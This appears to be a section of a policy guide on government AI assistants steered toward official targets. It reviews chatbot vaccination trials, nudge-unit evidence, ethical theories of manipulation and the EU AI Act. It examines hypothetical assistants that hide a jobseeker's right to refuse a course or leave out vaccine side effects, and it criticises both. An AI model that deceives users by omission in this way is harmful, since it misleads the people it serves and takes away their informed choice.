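For a target tied to a service, the social media experiment is probably the best guide to effects on opinions. The experiments on petitions and books show what is possible when acting takes little effort and people have agreed to a conversation. In the employment service example, the ministry needs to persuade one in fifteen of those who ask about training, or 6.7 percentage points, which is about a third of the effect on petitions. Taking a course requires much more effort than signing a petition, so we can't assume the assistant would achieve this, but the figure is not far-fetched.

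Political targets are different, because people seldom raise politics with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, and a site for passports and pensions probably gets even fewer such questions. If a government had its assistant slip praise for the president into answers about driving licences, it would probably have a tiny effect and irritate some users, as in the eight-week experiment. It would have a better chance of changing opinions when someone asks why her benefit has gone down, because she has brought up the policy herself and a defence of the cut would look like part of the answer.

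## Estimate the effect on vaccination, tax payment and benefit claims

Most official targets require more effort from people than signing a petition. A parent who wants her daughter vaccinated has to find a clinic, book an appointment, perhaps pay, and take the girl there. Several research teams have tested whether chatbots can get people to do this, and their results range from no detectable effect to an increase of more than 50 percentage points. A forecast for a government assistant based on a single trial could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

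### Two trials of the same vaccine

Two of the trials concern the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancer. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in ten middle schools in Shanghai and Anhui Province. Parents in 90 randomly chosen classes got a chatbot, while parents in another 90 got usual care, meaning whatever HPV promotion already existed locally. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and took its answers from a database of Chinese health authorities' material, much as a government assistant would.

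After two weeks, 92 of the 1,294 parents in the chatbot group (7.1%) had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, compared with 25 of 1,377 (1.8%) in the other group. The difference is 5.3 percentage points, or about one more girl vaccinated or booked for every 19 parents assigned to the chatbot.

Most of these were bookings. Only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the usual care group had received the vaccine, a difference of about one vaccination for every 80 parents. Counting bookings was reasonable because the version of the vaccine that parents preferred was so scarce that they often had to wait six months or longer. But the researchers checked only the vaccinations against official records and relied on parents' reports for the bookings.

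Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) got a less impressive result in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*. They recruited 1,297 parents online in the United States, Britain and Canada whose children had not had the HPV vaccine, or who weren't sure. One group saw nothing. Another spent at least three minutes reading about 600 words of their own government's web material on HPV. The other two groups spent at least three minutes with a chatbot that was instructed to encourage vaccination and given each parent's main reason for holding back. One version wrote in its normal style and the other kept to three sentences a message.

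Parents rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to vaccinate the child within a year. The table gives the rise in this rating compared with parents who saw nothing.

| | Straight after | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government material | 13.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Chatbot, normal style | 12.1 | 3.3 (could be zero) | 3.7 (could be zero) |
| Chatbot, short messages | 8.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 (could be zero) |

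Neither chatbot did better than the government material at any point, and by 45 days neither had a detectable effect on intentions. The researchers also detected no rise in vaccinations in any group.

Although the trial detected no rise in vaccination, it can't rule out an effect as large as the one in China. The fuller manuscript, *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (2025), estimates that the normal-style chatbot raised the odds of vaccination within 45 days by 72%, with a plausible range from a slight fall to more than a tripling. If 7% of children would have had the vaccine anyway, a rise to 12% would fall well within that range.

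### Why the two results differ

The most obvious difference is the comparison group. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the senior author of the 2026 trial, says in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026). Without the group that received government material, his team could have reported simply that chatbots raise parents' intentions. The Chinese trial had no such group. Parents in its chatbot group also received a link to the chatbot every four days, and Hou and colleagues accept that these reminders alone may have kept the vaccine in their minds.

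On the other hand, the researchers in the 2026 trial made people look at the government material for three minutes, which gave it an advantage it would not have in real life. A parent who would never finish an official web page might still type a question to an AI assistant.

A health ministry deciding whether to pay for a chatbot should compare it with a leaflet. To judge steering, researchers would instead compare a chatbot instructed to promote vaccination with a neutral one that answers the same questions. Neither trial included a neutral chatbot, so their results don't separate the effect of encouragement from the effect of having questions answered.

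Length of contact explains less than the study designs suggest. The Chinese parents had access to the chatbot for two weeks and the others had only a few minutes, but the typical Chinese parent logged in once, the median session lasted 2.9 minutes, and only a quarter of users spent more than about nine minutes on it in total. Timing may have mattered more, since the Chinese parents could open the chatbot when they had a question, while the others talked to it as part of a paid survey.

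The parents in the two trials were also very different. In China, 74% of those given the chatbot were already willing to vaccinate their daughters, in a region where families had to pay for the vaccine and few had done so. The parents in the 2026 trial put their likelihood of vaccinating at 27 out of 100 on average, in countries where health services routinely offer the vaccine. The Chinese chatbot mostly had to get willing parents to act, and it seems to have done this without changing many minds. Willingness fell slightly among parents both with and without the chatbot, but 49% of those given it consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the others. In the petition experiments, the effects on signing were also largest among people who already agreed.

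Finally, the studies measured different outcomes. When only completed vaccinations are counted, the difference in the Chinese study falls from 5.3 points to 1.2, and Sehgal and colleagues studied far too few parents to detect a difference that small.

### A government chatbot with a vaccination target

The trial closest to a real government service took place in Chaco, a poor province of Argentina. *A behaviourally informed chatbot increases vaccination rates in Argentina* (Brown, Barrera and colleagues, 2024) describes a WhatsApp chatbot that the Behavioural Insights Team developed with local partners, including the provincial health ministry, to get people to take their next COVID-19 dose. Users chose their replies from menus, and the chatbot was not a language model. It checked each person's eligibility in the government's vaccination database, found the nearest centre, asked them to pick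 a day, and sent a reminder the evening before.

The researchers divided 249,705 adults into three equal groups and checked official records four weeks later. In the group that received no message, 0.70% had been vaccinated. A single reminder raised this rate by 0.57 percentage points, and the chatbot raised it by 1.56. The chatbot therefore more than tripled the vaccination rate, but this meant about 1,300 extra doses among the 83,235 people in its group. At an estimated $46 per extra dose, that may still be good value.

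Only 25% of those who received the chatbot's first message clicked through. If all of the effect came from these people, it would be about six percentage points among them. The true figure is probably lower, because the first message was also a reminder and some people may have gone to a clinic without replying.

An ethics committee agreed that the researchers did not need to ask for consent, partly because asking could have affected the results, but the purpose of the messages was unmistakable to anyone who received them. The trial shows the effect of combining open promotion with practical help. Most of that help depended on the government's own records.

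### Larger effects, and some that went the wrong way

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults*, made a fairer comparison than most because all 374 participants in Hong Kong used a chatbot. Half received a standard video each month for four months. The other half received material chosen to suit how ready they were to be vaccinated, along with immediate answers to their questions. About a year later, 29.4% of the tailored group had received the free vaccine, compared with 18.7% of the standard group. Participants who reported a vaccination sent in a receipt. The gap of nearly 11 points suggests that tailoring matters, but the trial was small and the true gap could be anywhere from 2 to 19 points.

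The largest effect comes from another Hong Kong trial. *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* (Wong, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57.8% of South Asian residents given a chatbot had a flu vaccine, compared with 1.3% of those on a waiting list. The programme was much more intensive than a government assistant would normally offer. People logged in nine times on average, for about eight minutes each time, and could ask to speak to a trained research assistant. The app also helped them find a vaccination centre and book an appointment.

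Yet the same app had no significant effect on COVID-19 vaccination, which reached 2.0% in one group and 0.3% in the other. More than three quarters of the participants had caught COVID-19 in the previous year, so perhaps they saw little point in getting vaccinated. The flu result can't be a general measure of how persuasive the chatbot was.

Chatbots can also make people less willing to be vaccinated. *Effectiveness of chatbots on COVID vaccine confidence and acceptance* reports a trial with 2,045 guardians of unvaccinated children and older people in Thailand, Hong Kong and Singapore. In Hong Kong's child group, 26% of chatbot users became less willing to accept a vaccine, against 12% of non-users. In Singapore, 29% of users lost confidence in the vaccine's safety, against 10% of non-users. The trial compared many groups and measures, so one or two bad results could be chance. But *Mixed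 effectiveness of chatbots in increasing COVID-19 vaccine confidence in Asia*, a summary from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, which helped run the trial, reports that a week of use brought no overall benefit for confidence.

Li, Li and colleagues, in *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant*, gave 91 vaccine-hesitant adults in Hong Kong a five-week course with a chatbot, while 86 others received links to government websites. The chatbot had no clear effect on hesitancy, though people felt readier to be vaccinated. It also raised trust in the government by about half a standard deviation immediately after the course. The trust question covered only the government's vaccine information, and one of the five weekly lessons was about the government's own efforts against COVID-19. Still, such a programme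 could serve a political target by raising confidence in the government, even if the health ministry running it measured only vaccinations.

### What nudge units usually achieve

Because these results vary so much, a safer starting point is how much governments usually change behaviour when they try. For *RCTs to scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the records of all the trials run by two large American nudge units. One served federal agencies, and the other, a branch of the Behavioural Insights Team, mostly served cities. Across the 126 trials they analysed, which covered 23 million people, nudges raised the target behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The average in comparable studies from academic journals was 8.7 points.

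Most of this gap comes from publication bias, the tendency for studies with striking results to be written up and published more often than others. The bias is worst when studies are small. According to the earlier working paper, *RCTs to Scale* (2020), the typical academic study had 484 people in each treatment group, compared with about 10,000 in the typical nudge-unit trial.

Suppose a letter raises enrolment from 26% to 27.4%, and 100 research teams each test it on two groups of 484 people. In a test of that size, a difference must reach about 5.6 percentage points to be statistically significant. Around seven of the teams will see a rise that large by luck. If only those seven publish, the published estimates will all be at least four times the true effect, even though every team reported its data honestly.

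DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication explains about 70% of the gap. Most of the rest comes from differences in the type of nudge, since academics more often dealt with people in person while the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails.

Later work suggests that the published averages are too high. In 2022 two teams reanalysed a large collection of nudge studies. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) found no remaining evidence of an effect, and *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) reached a similarly sceptical conclusion. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a newer synthesis of 14 such reviews, covering more than 1,600 studies, in which the average effect was also indistinguishable from zero after correction.

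The nudge units' average of 1.4 points needs no correction of this kind, because they recorded every trial, including the failures. An average near zero also doesn't mean that every nudge fails. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) points out that nobody should expect hundreds of different interventions to have the same effect, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues pooled 269 reviews of nudges, incentives and other methods and found that, before any correction, the effects varied by slightly more than their average size.

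*Scaling Nudges* (2025) uses 123 earlier trials and two large new ones on COVID-19 vaccination to identify two reasons for the variation. Nudges work less well on people with little initial motivation. They also look less effective when researchers measure the outcome broadly, because some people only replace one action with another. For example, an employment service that counts only enrolments in its own course will overlook the fact that some of those jobseekers would otherwise have trained at a local college.

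The figure of 1.4 points also leaves out the strongest methods, because the analysis excluded payments and changes of default. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) reports that paying people 200 Swedish kronor, roughly $20, raised first-dose vaccination in a Swedish trial by 4.7 points, while four treatments without that payment changed it by between −2.1 and 0.8 points. Brown and colleagues estimate that booking a vaccination appointment for everybody by default has an effect closer to 10 points. The jobseeker who finds "a place in your name for Monday" faces this kind of default, so 1.4 points is probably too low an estimate for that version of the assistant.

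### Tax, benefits and job search

All the chatbot trials described above concern vaccines, so it would be rash to apply their results directly to other targets. The nudge-unit average is a better starting point for tax, benefits and job search, because the units worked on government revenue and employment more often than academics did. Their trials included a letter encouraging members of the armed forces to rejoin a savings plan and a city's postcard urging people to repair their homes. But people who use an assistant usually already have a question, unlike people who are sent a letter.

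An assistant probably has less effect on whether people pay their taxes, because someone who asks how to pay a bill generally intends to pay it, and someone who intends to evade it has no reason to ask. An assistant could still get people to pay sooner. That would look impressive if the tax authority counts payments made by the deadline, but it would add little to the total collected. The effect on how much people think they owe could be larger. A taxpayer told that a deduction is "often challenged" may give up a valid claim, and the extra revenue would look the same in the accounts as better compliance.

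Benefit claims have more in common with the Argentine trial. Many people who ask about a benefit want it but are stuck on a practical problem, such as not knowing whether they qualify or which form to use. An assistant that solves the problem might well have an effect of more than 1.4 points. But the ministry should count awards as well as applications, because an assistant that encourages everybody to apply will also produce more refusals.

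Effects on job search are likely to shrink at each step from advice to employment. In the Chinese vaccine trial, about half of the chatbot group spoke to a health professional, 7.1% booked or got vaccinated, and 1.3% had completed a vaccination when the trial ended. A jobseeker can choose to enrol in a course, but whether she is hired also depends on an employer. Even if employment rises among the assistant's users, some of them may have taken jobs that other applicants would otherwise have got. A ministry that reports only enrolments is therefore measuring the step where the assistant's effect is likely to be largest.

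### What the figures mean for 100,000 jobseekers

In the employment service example, where 20% of users already enrol, an effect of 1.4 or 5 percentage points would add this many enrolments a month:

| Effect on each person reached | Extra enrolments if it reaches all 100,000 | Extra enrolments if only 30,000 discuss the course |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 percentage points | 1,400 (enrolment rises to 21.4%) | 420 (20.4%) |
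| 5 percentage points | 5,000 (25%) | 1,500 (21.5%) |

The middle column applies to an assistant that contacts people first, as the Argentine chatbot did, and the last column to one that waits for a question. Even a five-point effect on those who ask would leave the ministry 500 enrolments short of a 22% target. An official who wants to hit the target therefore has a reason to make the assistant mention the course to people who came about something else, or send them notifications.

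Both trial results are averages over everyone assigned to a chatbot, whether or not they used it. The 5.3 points in China include the fifth or so of parents who apparently never used the chatbot, and the 1.56 points in Argentina include the three quarters of people who did not click through. Applying either figure only to the jobseekers who discuss the course would probably underestimate the effect.

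Predictions from inside government also need checking. DellaVigna and Linos asked people to guess the average effect of the nudge units' trials before seeing it. The median guess was 4 percentage points, nearly three times the true figure, while people who ran nudges professionally guessed about 2. If a ministry's business case for an assistant assumes a rise of five percentage points, the ministry should explain why a chatbot would have more than three times the effect of the average nudge.

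### A small average and the people it harms

Even a 1.4-point effect on all users would add 16,800 enrolments a year at almost no extra cost. If the course helps most of these people, the ministry has done a lot of good. This is the usual case for nudging, and it is strong for vaccines because nearly everyone eligible stands to benefit.

A training course is different because it is wrong for some of the people who could take it. If it is wrong for one in four of the extra trainees, 4,200 people a year will lose weeks they could have spent looking for work. The proportion could be higher than among people who enrol unprompted if the assistant mainly pressures jobseekers to enrol, since those who can see that the course suits them have often signed up already. It could be lower if the assistant mainly helps people who wanted to go but couldn't work out how to register, even if enrolment rises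 by the same amount.

The average effect can also come disproportionately from one group. Suppose the assistant raises enrolment by one point among 90,000 of its users, and by five points among the 10,000 who are most afraid of losing their payments. The overall rise is still 1.4 points, but the smaller group accounts for 500 of the 1,400 extra trainees. These people may be the least likely to say that the course is useless to them. The minister's monthly report would show only that enrolment was 21.4%. To learn about those 500 people, the ministry would have to break the figures down by group and ask the trainees, some months later, whether the course had been worth their time.

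## Judge whether the influence is ethically acceptable

The size of an effect doesn't settle whether a ministry may produce it. Telling pensioners about money they are owed might greatly increase claims, and hardly anyone would object, but a false threat to jobseekers is wrong even if they all ignore it. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about what makes influence acceptable since Thaler and Sunstein's book on nudging came out in 2008. Each position in that debate suggests a question to ask about a particular answer from a government assistant.

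### Choice, benefit and publicity

*Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (Hansen and Jespersen, 2013) breaks down Thaler and Sunstein's defence of their view, libertarian paternalism. Thaler and Sunstein argue that governments can't avoid influencing people's choices, because something always does, and that nudges leave every option open. They also argue that governments should nudge people only towards what those people would themselves judge to be good, and only in ways that satisfy the philosopher John Rawls's publicity principle, which rules out any policy that a government would be unable or unwilling to defend openly to its citizens.

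For the employment service's assistant, this means asking whether the jobseeker can still say no, whether she would agree on reflection that the course is good for her, and whether the minister could publish the assistant's instructions and defend them. The last question is the easiest to apply. The minister could defend an instruction to mention the course to people who want warehouse work, but not an instruction to withhold the fact that the course is voluntary until the user asks twice.

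All three questions leave gaps. Keeping an option open does little for people who don't know about it. Hansen and Jespersen add that the case for nudging rests on evidence that people often fail to act on their considered preferences, so its defenders can't also assume that people will easily resist a nudge they dislike.

Hausman (2022) points out in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that the test of what people would judge good for themselves measures choices against their "purified" preferences, although behavioural economists have found that people don't have a stable ranking of their options. An assistant can also change the preference that officials use to judge it. After ten minutes of praise for the course, a jobseeker may sincerely say that it suits her. It would be better to ask similar jobseekers who had used a neutral version of the assistant whether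 it suits them.

The publicity principle also has a gap, because a minister can have a good defence ready and never need to give it. Thaler and Sunstein recognise that their principle has limits, and would reject subliminal advertising, which flashes images too briefly for anyone to notice, even if the government announced it in advance. They object that such manipulation is "invisible and thus impossible to monitor", a description that also fits a hidden system prompt.

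### Freedom and autonomy

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch distinguish freedom from autonomy in a 2010 essay, quoted at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018). Freedom concerns which alternatives a person can choose, while autonomy is the extent to which people control their own evaluations and deliberation. A default barely affects freedom but can reduce autonomy, because the result partly reflects "the tactics of the choice architect", the person who arranged the options.

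Hausman and Welch compare a seat-belt law with a subliminal television message telling people to brush their teeth. A driver who buckles up to avoid a fine still makes a choice, though from a limited set, while a viewer who brushes because of the message does not. The method that looks milder may therefore be the greater threat. Gingerich (2015) quotes them as saying that attempts to undermine people's control over their deliberation are, on the face of it, as threatening to liberty, broadly understood, as open coercion. Gingerich also cites the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who sees "an element of insult" in Sunstein's enthusiasm for nudges.

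Sunstein disagrees, arguing in *Misconceptions about nudges* that nudges preserve freedom of choice and therefore people's capacity for agency. In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* (2015), he adds that people always exercise their agency within some arrangement of options. This is a good answer to critics who think nudges remove freedom, but not to Hausman and Welch, who had already granted that nudges preserve it.

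Hausman and Welch allow exceptions. They hold that shaping choices must be permissible where nobody can avoid it, and that cooling-off periods help people think without favouring either option. They also distinguish influence that makes someone's judgement worse from influence that merely replaces an accidental bias with a deliberate one of the same strength. Even in the second case, they think deliberate shaping imposes one person's will on another.

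On this view, one should ask whether the assistant gives the jobseeker reasons she can weigh. "Many warehouses ask for a forklift certificate" is such a reason, while "People who are serious about finding work don't usually miss it" relies on guilt. Hausman and Welch accept the objection that nobody persuades by reasons alone, since a soft smile or an air of authority always helps, but they still see a huge difference between trying to convince someone and trying to exploit their inattention.

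### Whether the person could notice

Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, first lists reasons people fail to do what a government wants. They may lack knowledge, put things off, give in to temptation or find the subject too unpleasant to think about, as many do with organ donation. In all these cases, a nudge can bring people's actions into line with what they want overall. Bovens is more worried about cases where people like you usually regret a choice but you think, perhaps rightly, that you are an exception, and cases where society gains from your decision but you may lose.

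Reserving places for jobseekers on Monday's course can help someone who meant to register and forgot. It can also enrol someone who has read the brochure and decided the course isn't for her, and someone who is there mainly because the ministry has places to fill.

Bovens also observes that the psychological mechanisms behind nudges typically "work better in the dark". People readily add an expensive radio to a new car on the day they buy it, but would never spend the same money on it the next day. When somebody points this out, they try to be more consistent. A government that wants a nudge to work therefore has some reason not to draw attention to it. (How far disclosure weakens real nudges is a matter for experiments.)

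Bovens distinguishes between announcing that the government uses a certain type of influence and making each instance detectable. The announcement alone isn't enough, because citizens who approved subliminal health messages in general would be giving the government open-ended permission, and the next message might support its re-election. His standard is that a watchful person could in principle spot each instance and expose it, though the government needn't label every one. This protects the minority who never wanted the government to nudge them.

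Hansen and Jespersen's standard is slightly more demanding. They call a nudge transparent if the people it affects could reasonably be expected to work out its purpose and method from the nudge itself. They combine this with a distinction between nudges that engage reflection and those that act on habits or reflexes.

| | People can work out the purpose and method | People cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Engages reflection** | A driving licence form asks every applicant about organ donation. Generally acceptable. | A doctor words the risks to favour one treatment. Avoid it unless each person explicitly consents. |
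| **Acts on habit or reflex** | An airline plays relaxing music during boarding. Acceptable if the organiser could defend it publicly and people can easily complain. | A cafeteria removes its trays to cut food waste. Tell people actively, and get at least their general consent. |

Hansen and Jespersen are strictest about hidden influence on reflection because the person influenced is also held responsible for the choice. If the assistant talks a jobseeker into the wrong course, her enrollment will be recorded as voluntary. They make a possible exception for enforcing important, democratically made laws when breaking them could directly harm others. That might allow hidden influence to prevent reckless driving, but not to stop a jobseeker from declining a voluntary course.

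Conversation nearly always engages reflection, so most of an assistant's answers belong in the top row, where transparency determines whether they are highly acceptable or hardly acceptable. Adding a sentence such as "The ministry wants more people to take this course" could move the forklift answer from hardly acceptable to highly acceptable.

### Influence that adapts to the person

A cafeteria display is the same for everyone, but *'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2016) examines influence that keeps changing. Yeung compares a speed bump, which slows an ambulance like any other vehicle, with Google Maps, which suggests a new route as soon as the driver ignores the first. Yeung calls such influence a hypernudge when it uses large amounts of data to personalise people's choices. It has three feedback loops: the system adjusts to what the individual does, sends data back to its operator for other uses,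 and adjusts to trends in the whole population.

GOV.UK Chat lacks most features of a hypernudge, but the employment service's assistant could have all of them. It might remember which reminder worked on a jobseeker, pass her new reply to the ministry, and use wording that had worked on thousands of others. An ordinary nudge ends when she refuses it, but a hypernudge can use her refusal to choose the next attempt. Google Maps also adjusts its directions, but toward a destination the driver chose, whereas an assistant steered by the ministry would adjust its messages to move her toward the ministry's target.

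Consent is a weak defence here. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters online would take 244 hours a year. Agreeing to share data is also different from agreeing to be deceived. Yeung imagines a Facebook notice saying that the news feed favours certain candidates. Users who read it and kept using Facebook might be giving "second-order consent", knowingly accepting that the service will withhold a certain kind of information. But few people read such notices, and continued use is weak evidence of consent when people, such as jobseekers, have no alternative to the service.

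In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) focus on whether the influence is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness. One of their examples is Uber, which told drivers trying to log off that they were just short of an arbitrary earnings figure. The number was true, but Uber used it to exploit people's preoccupation with goals. An employment service could do much the same by telling a jobseeker that her work plan was "90% complete" and lacked only a training course.

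Their companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), emphasises targeting, which matters when an assistant can identify people who are afraid of losing their payments. Susser and colleagues also think that people may tolerate some interference in their shopping but should expect less in politics. An investigator should therefore apply a stricter standard to targets for public support for the government than to targets for course enrolment. The hidden-influence definition doesn't cover open nagging, but nagging would probably fail Hausman and Welch's test because repeating a request doesn't give someone a reason to comply.

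In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Sunstein explains how true statements can deceive. A house seller might truthfully say that the house has needed no repairs for ten years, while knowing that it will need many in the next six months. Sunstein presumes that manipulation is wrong, but thinks that a good enough reason, such as protecting someone's health, can sometimes outweigh the wrong. In the chapter *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, he argues for a moral right not to be manipulated and describes some manipulators as thieves. That description can fit the employment service, since a jobseeker steered onto the wrong course loses weeks that she never knowingly agreed to give up.

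This means a ministry has to justify any manipulation. It also seems fair to ask it for evidence that an open method wouldn't have worked.

### Teaching people to choose

*Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* quotes the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff, who describe nudging as "exploiting people's cognitive and motivational deficiencies" to help them choose as their better selves would. They prefer boosts, which improve people's competence so they can make better decisions themselves.

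The employment service's assistant could teach the jobseeker how to judge any training course instead of promoting its own. She could learn to ask how many trainees found work, how many similar people found work without training, and what else she could do with the time. She would still have this knowledge after the ministry's course closed. This kind of teaching, called a boost, also needs her cooperation, so she can refuse it by no longer paying attention.

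Boosts have drawbacks. Someone who asks when her payment will arrive doesn't want a lesson in statistics, and someone who is about to lose her home may be too distressed to follow one. A boost can also be slanted. If the ministry's course has a high completion rate but few of its graduates find jobs, an assistant could teach people to compare courses by completion rate. To check for slant, reviewers can ask whether the lesson would sometimes lead people to turn down the ministry's course.

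### Do the usual replies survive a private conversation?

Thaler and Sunstein call opposition to nudging a "literal non-starter" because no presentation is neutral. Someone has to decide, for example, which dish comes first in a cafeteria. Hansen and Jespersen answer that this overlooks the difference between accidental and deliberate influence. The fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't by itself justify influencing people deliberately, just as the fact that everyone dies doesn't entitle anyone to kill. They also point to designs that are nearly neutral, such as ballot papers that list candidates in random order.

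The reply that influence is unavoidable still has some force for language models, since even Fisher and colleagues' "neutral" chatbot shifted opinions. But it is much weaker when the question has a short factual answer. "No, it is voluntary" may not be perfectly neutral, but the ministry could clearly have included it.

Elected governments may pursue public goals, as defenders also say, but approval of a goal doesn't extend to every method of reaching it, and voters can't judge a method they don't know about. In *Nudge and Democracy*, Farrell (2011) writes that he and Cosma Shalizi object to nudging mainly because it lacks feedback, not because it is coercive. People who dislike a tax complain about it, but jobseekers who don't realise the assistant pushed them onto a course will either complain about the course or not complain at all.

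Writers with quite different politics share this concern. A 2006 article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argues that taxes and bans are easier to monitor than soft paternalism, and that governments have a strong incentive to abuse persuasion. In *The Power to Nudge*, the philosopher Schmidt describes critics' worry that inconspicuous nudges are hard to control, whether individually or democratically.

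A third defence is that people often approve of nudges when asked. But Hansen and Jespersen, citing Ipsos MORI research from 2012, warn that people can give inconsistent answers about when the state may influence behaviour, depending on how abstract the question is. Someone may approve of "helping jobseekers into training" and then object when she learns what the assistant left out of its answer to her. General approval also comes from the whole public, including many who will never need the employment service.

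All three replies are weaker when the influence happens in a private chat. Every diner in a cafeteria can see where the salad is, and a regular customer can see that it has moved. A jobseeker sees only her own answer and can't compare it with the answers other people got, or with the one she would have got without the ministry's instruction. Even if she is watchful, she can't notice a missing sentence unless she already knows what it should say. Steering by omission therefore fails Bovens's test, and in this respect it is more like a subliminal image than like the cafeteria.

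The resemblance is only partial, because the jobseeker can ask a follow-up question, open a link to the official rules or compare answers with a friend, and researchers can send the assistant thousands of test questions. Bovens imagines a similar check, in which watchdogs use special equipment to look for subliminal images. He welcomes such watchdogs but thinks people should also be able to unmask manipulation for themselves. An assistant that adapted to each user would make that even harder, because two friends who got different answers couldn't tell whether their circumstances or the enrolment target explained the difference.

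A ministry could address much of the ethical problem by publishing the assistant's instructions and telling users, during the conversation, what it wants them to do. Voters could then judge the method, and the jobseeker could give the advice less weight.

### Three cases

The writers above didn't discuss these cases, so the table applies their positions to each.

| Position | Mentioning an unclaimed benefit | Urging a vaccine with selected true facts | Leaving out the right to refuse the course |
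|---|---|---|---|
| Thaler and Sunstein (2008) | Acceptable | Acceptable only if the ministry would defend the selection publicly | Unacceptable |
| Hausman and Welch | Acceptable | Doubtful, because officials chose the reasons for their effect | Unacceptable |
| Bovens | Acceptable | Unacceptable if a watchful parent couldn't find the gap | Unacceptable |
| Hansen and Jespersen | Acceptable | Unacceptable without the parent's consent | Unacceptable |
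| Yeung | Acceptable, but less so if it relies on profiling | Deceptive without specific consent | Deceptive |
| Susser and colleagues | Acceptable | Manipulative if it exploits a weakness | Manipulative |
| Sunstein (2025) | Acceptable | Presumptively wrong if it misleads, but health might justify it | Deceptive and very hard to justify |

A retired man asks about help with heating and mentions that his pension is small. The assistant answers, then adds that he may qualify for Pension Credit, a top-up for pensioners on low incomes, and explains how to check. It mentions the benefit because the ministry told it to increase take-up. The official target influenced the answer, but a good adviser would have said the same. The man merely lacked knowledge, in Bovens's terms, and he can easily ignore the suggestion.

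The case becomes harder if he says he would rather not claim. An adviser might reasonably explain once that he is entitled to the money. It would be different if the assistant then used his records to repeat the suggestion whenever he fell behind with a bill. This kind of profiling troubles Yeung, even though the man would probably be better off if he gave in. Thaler and Sunstein could accept the reminders if he later said he was glad of them.

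A parent asks whether the HPV vaccine is safe for her daughter. An assistant making an open recommendation might say that the health ministry advises the vaccine, that it prevents most cervical cancers, that sore arms are common and that serious reactions are very rare. The steered answer is true but leaves out the sore arms and the rare reactions.

The theories differ most on whether the omission is ethically acceptable. If all that matters is whether the girl ends up protected, the omission seems trivial, and a ministry could argue that mentioning rare reactions would frighten parents out of a good decision. Sunstein's later position leaves room for this argument, but Hansen and Jespersen's leaves little, because selective wording of medical risks is their standard example of manipulating a choice. Hausman and Welch's view is harder to apply because the parent is given facts rather than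 tricked, yet officials have decided in advance what she should conclude and removed whatever might lead her to a different conclusion.

The test of what people would judge good for themselves is hard to apply here because the parent is deciding for her daughter, who has the strongest interest in the outcome and isn't in the conversation. The daughter's interest is a good reason to recommend the vaccine firmly, but a weaker reason to hide its side effects, since the parent needs to know what to watch for afterwards. A ministry would also have little evidence that hiding them is necessary, because the two HPV trials described earlier didn't test whether leaving out side effects persuades more parents than an honest recommendation. The open recommendation is acceptable under every position in the table, so a health ministry would need a very good reason to use anything else.

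**The right to refuse.** The jobseeker asks whether she has to take the course, and the assistant tells her only that her group starts on Monday. Every position gives grounds to object to this answer, though the grounds differ. She can legally refuse but doesn't know it, so she doesn't have the real choice that Thaler and Sunstein require. The assistant also gives her no reason to weigh. Its answer exploits her fear for her payments and, like the house seller's remark, uses a true statement to create a false belief, in this case that she has to take the course.

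Even if the course then gets her a job and she is delighted, her good result doesn't justify the instruction. The ministry couldn't have known the course would help her when it wrote the instruction, and other jobseekers still wasted weeks.

Hausman and Welch's seat-belt example suggests comparing the misleading answer with open compulsion. If the ministry thinks the course is so valuable that people shouldn't know they can refuse it, it could openly make the course compulsory. That would be harsher, since people could lose money for not attending, and many jobseekers would be worse off than under the misleading answer. But they would know the government was making them go, and could challenge the rule or vote against the ministers who introduced it. A defender of autonomy might therefore prefer compulsion to hiding the right to refuse, while someone concerned only with jobseekers' welfare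 might prefer the opposite. Both should prefer an assistant that says the course is voluntary and then makes the best honest case for it.

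## Apply the law on manipulation, propaganda and social scoring

An answer that fails every ethical test can still be legal, because none of the main laws in the European Union, the United States or Britain outright forbids a public body from hiding an official target from the people who use its assistant. An assessor has to look at laws written for related problems, such as harmful AI, government propaganda and the misuse of personal data, and work out how far each one applies.

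### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's 2024 AI Act bans certain uses of AI by public bodies as well as companies. The bans have applied since February 2025, and national authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

The ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), applies only if four conditions hold together:

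- Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
- The decision causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

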